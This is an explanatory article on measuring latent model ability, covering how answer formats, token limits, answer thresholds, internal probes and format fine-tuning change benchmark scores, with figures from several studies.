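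*Lost in Formatting* (2026) tested models that extract facts from text and found that changing only the output format shifted scores by more than 40% in some cases, and that no format was best in every case. An evaluator who suspects that a required format lowers accuracy therefore needs at least three runs for each format: one in free form, one that requests the format, and one that also enforces it.

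### Reasoning first and formatting later

If the required format interferes with the model's reasoning, accuracy should fall less when the model finishes reasoning before it formats its answer. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, the model answered freely and then received a second request to put its reply into the format. Compared with answering and formatting at once, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. On MATH-500, Qwen3 8B scored 8 points below its free-form score when it did both at once, and 1 point below when it reformatted afterwards.

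The second request doesn't include the correct answers, so the recovery is good evidence that the models could solve many of the questions they had missed. But it may overstate the effect. Reformatting should not change accuracy, yet on GPQA the reformatted replies from Olmo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher than its free-form replies. The extra step probably gave the model another chance to answer, perhaps when its first reply had ended without a clear choice.

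The other approach was to switch on the models' thinking mode, which produces reasoning in a hidden passage before the visible reply. Accuracy rose in 43 of the 72 combinations and fell in 11, for an average gain of 9.2 points overall. With thinking on, requiring a format lowered the open models' accuracy by no more than about 3 points on any of the three reasoning tests, averaged over the formats. The hidden reasoning was about as long whatever the format, and rarely referred to it. Thinking did not eliminate the gap in writing quality.

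When the models answered without thinking first, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free reply to the same question. Correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed most, in either direction, which suggests that the format had cut the models' working short or misdirected it. Overall, about a quarter of the answers that were correct in free form became wrong in a structured reply. Some of these would have changed anyway, because the researchers sampled tokens at random and took only one reply to each question.

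### Schema length and token limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the harm depends on how much capacity a model has left after solving the problem. The main test used 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset and a JSON schema (a specification of the fields) much longer than the one in *The Format Tax*. The prompt was 1,774 characters long and asked for, among other things, a restatement of the problem, a strategy, likely mistakes and a check of each step.

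A long prompt might lower accuracy by itself, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Short prompt, free form | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

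Haiku lost 8.0 points when it had to provide the extra content and another 28.2 when it had to do so in JSON. Most of that second loss came from the 2,048-token limit on replies, which 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit. When the scorer could not read a reply as JSON, it took the last number in the reply as the answer, which was usually wrong if the reply was unfinished. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% of replies hit the limit and Haiku scored 84.0%. The remaining loss of 4.7 points is smaller than the 8.0 points Haiku lost with the prose prompt at the shorter limit, so it may have little to do with JSON.

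On problems that both models solved with the short prompt, Sonnet's median reply was 94 tokens long and Haiku's was 665.

The token limit does not explain GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy. None of the model's replies reached the limit, and raising it to 8,192 tokens only increased the score from 34% to 36%. Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with doing the mathematics, but did not examine the models' internals to test this.

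Simpler schemas did much less damage:

| Model | Free form | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply with the answer-only schema, but for a different reason than it fell with the full schema. The answer-only prompt required a reply containing only a number in JSON, so the model could not write out its working. Adding one reasoning field eliminated this drop.

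Forced function calling had a similar effect. In function calling, the model replies by filling in the inputs of a program instead of writing to the user. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply this way, it scored 10%, compared with 60% in free form. It wrote no working before the call, so any reasoning had to go into the inputs. When the function was optional, the model used it for only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. OpenAI's ordinary JSON mode gave 51%, and that drop from 60% could be due to chance.

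Fan also told models to solve each problem freely and put the solution into JSON at the end of the same reply. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's accuracy loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the JSON in this test had three main fields instead of seven. Haiku had lost no accuracy with a similarly short schema, so the simpler format could account for much of its recovery.

With 100 problems, differences of 28 or 36 points are too large to be chance, but smaller ones are uncertain. On 133 problems from AIME, the mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.092). A 4-point drop on GPQA Diamond was not significant either. Combined, the two results are significant (p = 0.024), but Fan calls this analysis exploratory, and the result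 is no longer significant when a third test, on which the format made almost no difference, is added.

Sonnet at first showed no measurable loss of accuracy from the required format, but that result did not hold in a later repeat of the full-schema test. It scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model.

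### Why the two studies disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

*The Format Tax* found that requesting JSON raised Haiku's accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.1 points, while *Capacity, Not Format* found a 36-point loss. The two studies used different schema lengths and token limits, and their problems differed in difficulty, since MATH-500 also includes easier ones.

Haiku's large loss appeared when hard problems needed long working, the schema demanded a lot of extra text, and the limit left too little room for both. Haiku lost nothing on Fan's hard problems when the schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, as in the study by Lee and colleagues. On the much easier GSM8K problems, it scored 96% both with and without the full schema. Neither the difficulty of the problems nor the long schema can therefore explain the disagreement alone.

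### No significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion, reporting that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. They compared GPT-4o's free-form answers with its answers in three data formats (JSON, XML and YAML) on eight tasks, using five versions of the instructions that cast the model as, for example, a teacher or a detective.

The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of a task and a format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. In 21 of the 24 pairs, the format had no significant effect at either level. In the other three, YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%, JSON lowered accuracy on a task about people swapping balls from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML lowered accuracy on a programming task from 83.1% to 79.1%.

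A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, especially in a small sample. One of the tasks had only 40 questions, and its rise from 25% to 33% with JSON was not significant. On four of the others, GPT-4o already got about 89% or more right in free form, and the schema was short and put the reasoning first. *Capacity, Not Format* also found little or no harm under these conditions.

The same study found accuracy losses in other models. On the ball-swapping task, JSON lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 98.5% to 85.9%, while the reasoning model o3 scored 100% in all three formats. Function calling did not significantly lower GPT-4o's accuracy on any task, probably because the function had a field for reasoning before the one for the answer.

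### Do weaker models lose more?

A required format is an example of an auxiliary task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such demands harm weaker models more. They gave 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters an easier and a harder version of each of four tasks, and called the difference in performance the demand gap.

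In one task, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The harder version required the model to write the coat's price. The easier version only compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, $3. The two language tasks used the direct method from Hu and Levy's study as the easier version and their prompting method as the harder one.

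The gap shrank as models grew, significantly in three of the four tasks but not in the one about prices. It also changed during training, as copies of OLMo 7B saved at different stages showed ability earlier on the easier versions of two tasks. Guessing may explain part of the result for a task about number patterns, because a model that can't do the task can sometimes pick the right option but will almost never write the right digits. Guessing cannot explain the result for predicting the last word of a passage, where neither version offered options.

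Hu and Frank did not test chat models or output formats, and the evidence that a required format lowers accuracy more in weaker models is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that a format request lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 5.8 points and that of the much smaller SmolLM3 3B by only 3.4. Fan found that models that did better on other tests tended to lose less, with a moderate correlation of 0.50 across 16 combinations of model and test. But the long schema affected Haiku and Sonnet very differently, although they were almost equally accurate in free form, so a model's free-form score is a poor guide to how a format will affect it.

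### When the loss is a real limit

If an evaluator requires JSON only to make grading easier, the JSON score understates the model's ability by however much accuracy the model regains with a free reply or a longer token limit. For Haiku, the longer limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points. The evaluator can still make grading easier by asking for JSON after the model has finished its working.

If a company's software needs the full schema in a single reply of at most 2,048 tokens, 52.5% is the better forecast of how often Haiku will answer such problems correctly. The lower accuracy is then a limit of the whole system, and the company may be able to remove it by shortening the schema or allowing longer replies. The company should test the version it will use, because a free-form score would overestimate that version's accuracy.

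A safety team testing whether a model can help with something dangerous should not rely on a score from a restrictive format, because an attacker can ask for a free-form reply. The team should also try a simple structured format, since GPT-5.4 nano solved more logic puzzles that way. If one fix doesn't raise the score, the model may still have the ability. Quadrupling the token limit barely changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, but letting the model solve the problem before writing a shorter JSON reply brought its accuracy back to nearly the free-form level.

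## Testing whether a model holds an answer it does not give

If a score stays low after an evaluator raises the token limit and allows free-form replies, the evaluator can examine what the model computes before it answers. The output scores are the easiest place to start, because a harness that runs the model itself already has them. A probe takes more work, since training it requires the model's internal activations and a set of questions with known answers.

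### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested whether models can check a logical argument. The researchers gave the models premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. They used 600 arguments, covering 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid version that differed by a single edit. In 527 of the invalid versions, the edit reversed a statement, for example by negating it.

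Qwen3 0.6B, a very small chat model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Reversing the order of the two answer options made no difference. Nothing in its replies suggests that it can tell a valid conclusion from an invalid one.

The model's logit margins (YES minus NO) suggest that it holds an answer it does not give. They were positive every time, which is why the model always answered YES, but they tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

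Suppose a model gives three valid conclusions margins of 5, 4 and 3, and three invalid ones margins of 3.5, 2 and 1. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES six times and gets three right. Raising the threshold for YES from zero to 2.5 would give five right answers without changing the ranking.

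Qwen3 0.6B had an AUC of 0.887, but its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only when the model gave YES at least 19 times the probability of NO. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%. This method needs no labelled examples, but it relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

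Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUC on those trials rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have moved the threshold more than they taught the model logic. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the extra accuracy probably came from the reasoning rather than from answers the model already had.

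The researchers also varied the wording, answer labels and answer order for five models from three families. In the 90 set-ups that used meaningful words as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was close to chance, however well the margin ranked the conclusions. The AUC varied much less across prompts than accuracy did.

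A threshold fitted for one prompt therefore can't simply be reused for another. When two wordings had similar average margins, a threshold from one gave 77% to 83% accuracy on the other. When their averages were two standard deviations apart, accuracy was 63% to 75%.

The base version of Qwen3 0.6B also answered YES almost every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so chat training did not create this preference. The base version of Qwen3 4B had almost no bias and scored 91.4%.

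### Earlier corrections for label bias

Researchers had known for years that language models favour some answer labels whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that a model's predictions shift with the order of the worked examples and with how often each label appears in them. Their remedy is to replace the question with a meaningless placeholder such as "N/A", see which label the model prefers, and correct for that preference. With two labels, this comes down to a subtraction:

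corrected margin = margin for the question − margin for the placeholder

Holtzman and colleagues applied the same idea by dividing an option's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase. In multiple-choice tests, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly a model prefers particular options regardless of content, and removed that preference from its scores.

The placeholder method did not work on the logic task. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B only to 55.9%, and the estimated bias changed by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this model's preference for YES depends on having real content in the prompt. An evaluator should therefore estimate the bias from real questions that are not in the test.

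### Three explanations for a score at chance

A threshold is only one possible reason for uninformative replies. Comparing the margin with a probe helps to tell the reasons apart:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed answer | Near chance | High | Only a method that uses the model's internals |
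| Absent answer | Near chance | Near chance | Neither, because there is nothing to recover |

Villuri and colleagues trained their probes on the activations from 29 logical structures and tested them on the thirtieth. For Qwen3 0.6B the probe reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin. The difference of 0.076 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.096, so the output scores lack some of the information in the activations. But most of the information the probe found was already in the output scores, and a misplaced threshold kept it from showing in the model's answers.

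Larger models in the same family needed less repair:

| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO can follow | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one when it replied freely. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and 93.7% of the others were correct. The threshold did not cause the worse result.

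To check that the method can also report when a model holds no answer, the researchers built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge a statement about where the ant ends up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not reveal whether the statement was true. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

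Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task, though both AUCs are low. "Absent" here means only that a linear probe could not find the answer before the model wrote anything. The model might still follow a longer path if it could write down each step.

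One failure does not fit any of the three diagnoses. When the prompt told Qwen3 4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the AUC of the margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the model almost perfectly separated the conclusions that followed from those that did not, but attached the wrong letters to them. Moving the threshold cannot fix this because the ranking is reversed.

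### Hidden factual knowledge

Questions about facts are harder to test this way, because they have many possible answers instead of two. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows the answer to a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score / all pairs

K is similar to an AUC calculated within a single question, and its value depends on which score is used to rank the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

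One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers. Two are correct and four are wrong, so there are eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
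|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Ranking the answers by how likely the model is to write them puts "Volvo" above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges each candidate separately, "Volvo" beats two wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" beats three and ties with "BMW Group", but a tie earns no credit. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. However, it scores all six candidates, including "Volvo Buses", below 0.5, so using 0.5 as the cutoff for a correct answer would reject them all.

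The full study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and who wrote particular books. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model mark them. When the model had not produced the correct answer, which happened on 64% of questions, they added it from their dataset. They trained the probes on 2,000 separate questions, chosen because the model had already answered them correctly.

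The probe gave a higher K than any of three external scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between a K of 0.50 and one of 0.70. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A misplaced threshold can't explain these gaps, because K depends only on how the answers to one question rank against each other.

The gap between the probe and the external scores might be partly due to weak external scores. The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but the study could only try a few. The best of the three came from asking the model to judge a candidate answer by choosing A for correct or B for incorrect, and arbitrary labels of this kind reversed the ranking in the logic task. Asking for YES or NO, or giving worked examples, might have narrowed the gap. The probe was also trained on 2,000 marked questions, while the external scores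 used none.

### Right answers that never appear

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

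The probe's training makes it less likely that it simply picked out the answer that had come from elsewhere. The correct answers in the training set were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from deliberately random sampling, so if anything the probe would have learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability. Chance also explains some of the probe's successes, since even a random ranking will put the correct answer first on some questions, most often those with few wrong candidates.

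These cases show recognition more than recall. The researchers had to supply the correct answer before the probe could choose it, much as a multiple-choice test does, so they don't show that the model could have come up with the answer by itself. The effect on accuracy reflects this:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's normal reply | 21.2% |
| The most probable of 1,000 sampled answers | 22.3% |
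| The probe's favourite among the sampled answers | 23.7% |
| The probe's favourite after adding the correct answer | 32.0% |

Without help, the probe scored 2.5 points higher than the model's normal reply and 1.4 points higher than simply choosing the most probable answer. The other 8.3 points required help from someone who already had the answer. Only the gain made without help counts as latent competence under the definition used earlier.

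### The right answer among the top five tokens

A simpler argument for hidden knowledge uses only the model's most probable next tokens. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of general facts, Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of its five most probable tokens matched it 57.9% of the time.

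This is weaker evidence than a ranking of complete answers. Five guesses will beat one even if the model has only narrowed the answer down to a few possibilities. The matching rule was also generous. A token counted if it shared three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Houston" would match "Boston". To interpret the 57.9%, an evaluator would need to know how often the same five tokens match the answer to some other question.

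The results for larger models are another reason for doubt. With the top 100 tokens, Llama 3 8B found the answer to 67.8% of questions about well-known books, while the much larger Llama 3 70B found only 44.2%. The smaller model may have known more about books, but the measure may also reward a model for spreading its probability over many word fragments.

Tao, Wang and colleagues also tried to recover some of the answers. Their prompt let models reply "unsure", so they blocked the tokens for that reply to make the model say something else. For Llama 3 70B, this raised the share of correct answers on well-known DBpedia subjects from 11.2% to 23.0%, but most other gains were much smaller. Some models evidently fail to give answers that they could give. But blocking "unsure" also makes a model guess, and some guesses will be right.

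### What else a probe might pick up

A probe learns from labeled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model represents. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels. A probe that can learn them is powerful enough to succeed without relying on the model's representations. Villuri and colleagues ran a related check on their logic task by shuffling the labels within each logical structure, and the real result differed clearly from the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.001).

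The wording of the question or answer may also hint at whether the answer is correct. An invalid conclusion can sound odd by itself, for instance because it contains a negation. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving the model no argument to check, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. This could also explain part of the margin's AUC of 0.887, and so part of the rise to 81% accuracy.

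The result is cleaner for edits that kept all the words and only swapped who did what. On these edits, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that Qwen3 0.6B was using the premises.

Cues matter even more when a model writes its own answer. In another experiment, models had to write the conclusion themselves. For Qwen3 4B, ten visible features of the reply, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted whether it was correct with an AUC of 0.947. A probe reached 0.818, and combining it with the visible features did not improve the prediction. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without looking inside the model. Marking by keywords made the probes look better than they were, because it partly rewards the same visible features.

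Probes can also repeat what the output already shows. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the average probe signal across 14 models. The remainder varied with the model's design and training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to a predictor based on the output raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the identifier alone was almost enough to predict how the answer was marked.

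*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes of model activations with simple features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. Activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper suggests that correctness may be harder to find than refusal because it depends partly on facts outside the model. A model's activations must contain the decision whether to refuse, but they need not represent whether an answer is correct.

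The strongest results on the other side come from *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which trained linear models on language models' activations with only a few dozen labeled examples. The linear models often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models did in their written answers. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and for one that reasons at length before answering. The linear models also beat the written answers when the researchers trained them only on other statistics. This makes it less convincing to attribute their accuracy to what the labeled examples taught them about the statistic, such as its usual range.

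A probe is also unlikely to have found a general representation of truth. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that activations contain information about whether an answer is true, but that probes carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. An evaluator should therefore not rely on a probe trained on trivia to assess answers in mathematics.

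### Checking against the training data

Most studies of hidden knowledge have to assume that a fact was in the model's training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could check, because the developers of OLMo 2 published its training data. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about things that appear often in the data and things that appear exactly once. For those that appear once, the paper reports a probe score of 84% and an accuracy of 54%, and finds that the difference shrinks in larger models.

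The two percentages aren't on the same scale, since the probe score measures how well activations separate right answers from wrong ones and the other figure counts correct choices. The 30-point difference between them therefore doesn't measure how many facts the model holds but does not give. Across all the facts that appeared in training, the largest model's probe score was lower than its accuracy, at 71.3% compared with 83.0% on academic questions.

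A more informative comparison uses questions about events after the training data ended. Probes scored between 51% and 64% on these questions, compared with 71% to 83% on facts from training, so they were probably not just responding to the style of the questions. The comparison is flawed, however, because Ye and colleagues kept only those newer questions that the models had consistently got wrong in an open-ended version.

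### Gains that hide losses

A probe that is more accurate than the model may still get some questions wrong that the model gets right. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a typical result in which a model is about 70% accurate and a probe about 75%. The same totals would result if the probe corrected the model on 12% of the questions and was wrong on another 7% that the model had answered correctly, so the difference does not show that the model has hidden knowledge on 5% of the questions.

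On the logic task, Qwen3 4B got 82 of 1,200 trials wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, so it made about 60 errors. Thirty were on trials the model also got wrong, and about 30 were on trials the model got right. The evaluator should therefore report both corrections and new errors, and repeat the comparison with a second probe to see whether it corrects the same questions.

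### Information the model does not use

Belinkov (2022) warned that even when a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may not use that information to write its reply. The usual test is steering, which means changing the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the reply changes. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the direction that best detects a behaviour may not be one that controls it, even when a probe separates the cases perfectly. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because another direction might have worked. Villuri and colleagues did not steer their models in this way, so their probe results remain correlations.

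Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied models' attempts to solve mathematics problems that have no solution. Their benchmark has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions in which information is missing or contradictory. For each of seven models, they trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. Across the models, the first probe's AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.872 and the second's from 0.831 to 0.937.

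The researchers then hinted in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable. The models invented fewer solutions, and the hint mostly changed the predictions of the probe for what the model would write. With a strong hint, on 55.2% of unsolvable problems for Gemma 4 31B, only that probe changed its prediction, and on 8.4% only the solvability probe did. This fits the idea that the model had already registered the flaw and needed prompting to mention it. Steering along the two directions also made models more likely to say a problem had no solution.

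Xiros and colleagues trained the first probe on whether each problem was solvable, which is only a stand-in for the model's own view. The probe might have learned to detect traces of the editing that made the problems unsolvable. Calling it a measure of what the model knows would therefore be too strong. There was also little knowledge to reveal in Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUC was 0.655.

### Large gains over a low baseline

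The apparent size of a hidden gain can depend on the comparison used. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correctness Is a Direction* that a model's activations contain more information about which answer is correct than its output uses. Their method averages the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers to 50 questions with known answers. This average gives a direction, and the software picks the option whose activations lie furthest along it.

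This raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, from 48% to 80%. It also raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, from 28.7% to 80.4%.

The size of these gains depends on the baseline, which scored each option by the probability of its full wording, adjusted for length. *Models Know Models Best* found that this method, known as the cloze format, gave much lower scores on MMLU than lettered options did.

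A score of 48% in that format is weak evidence of how well a 7-billion-parameter model does when it sees the options and picks a letter. Part of the gain on ARC-Challenge may therefore come from a scoring rule that understated the ability the model can show in its answers. Comparing the direction's accuracy with that of the model's own letter choices on the same questions would show how much.

The gains on TruthfulQA were the largest, but they depended on where the direction came from. A direction learned from science questions raised TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points for three small models, while one learned from TruthfulQA itself raised them by 38 to 45 points. Armstrong and colleagues took this to mean that models represent several kinds of correctness separately, in line with the findings of Orgad and colleagues. The direction may instead capture what correct answers on that test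 look like, perhaps because they sound more cautious. Scoring the options without the question would help distinguish these explanations, as removing the premises did on the logic task.

The method also failed on free-form answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions, then used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's normal replies. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%.

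### Looking for facts with prompts alone

None of these internal tests works on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore tested 13 models by prompting. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the missing part. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that context, two of which reversed the fact. For example, a model that can say where Oasis played its first gig should also be able to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

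By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but frontier models could not recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking first. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the hidden knowledge found in studies like *Inside-Out* may be of this kind, in which case the right prompt could bring it out without a probe.

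The scoring is more lenient for storage than for recall, which makes the gap between them look larger. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task and question would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to recall only 66% (0.9⁴), even though all of them were equally hard for it. In practice, results for the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller. The original text may also help a model work out an answer it had not memorised, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

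One of their findings does not depend on the two standards. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from four options. Guessing from the options helped equally with both kinds of question, so the models seem to have had the reversed facts in some form but failed to retrieve them. Where this pattern appears, an open-ended score understates what the model can recognise. It is still the right score for someone who needs the model to produce the answer unaided.

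## Training a model on the answer format before testing

An evaluator who can train a model can also check whether it has abilities that its score doesn't reflect. The evaluator briefly trains a copy of the model on separate questions in the test's answer format, then runs the test again. If the score rises sharply, the model probably already had the ability, because a few hundred questions are enough to teach it the format but not a subject like medicine or law.

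### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

Suppose a model scores 30% on a medical test with four options per question. The evaluator first checks that the software can read the replies, and tries better prompts and a longer token limit. The evaluator then trains a copy of the model on 200 other questions in the same format, and the copy scores 65% on the original test with the same prompt and scoring rule.

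The extra 35 points could come from knowledge the model already had, from medical facts in the 200 questions, or from a shortcut in the test that the training revealed. Further training runs, each with one change, help to separate these explanations:

| Change to the training | Result to expect if the model already had the ability |
|---|---|
| Use only 20 questions | Much of the gain remains |
| Use geography questions in the same format | The medical score rises about as much |
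| Shuffle the answer letters so that they are random | Some of the gain may remain |
| Use the same medical questions in a different format | The gain is much smaller |
| Train a model that has read little about medicine | Its score stays near 25% |

Training on shuffled answer letters gives the least clear result, because it shows the model the format without any correct answers but also teaches it to ignore the question. If the score still rises, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability. If it doesn't, either the original gain came from learning the correct answers, or the shuffled training hid an ability the model already had.

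A model that had memorised the test would pass all these checks, because it also had the answers before the extra training. The evaluator therefore needs some test questions written after the model's original training ended.

### One question in four formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether training on several question formats helps a model use what it knows (*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, 2026). They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and had language models rewrite each one as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. Every version had three wordings, and a model was counted as solving a version if it got at least two of them right. No question appeared in both the training and test data, even in another format.

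The table shows results for GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The 30% is the share of training questions that appeared in all four formats. The other 70% appeared only as multiple choice.

| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Multiple choice | True/false | Blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
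| 30% in four formats, chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
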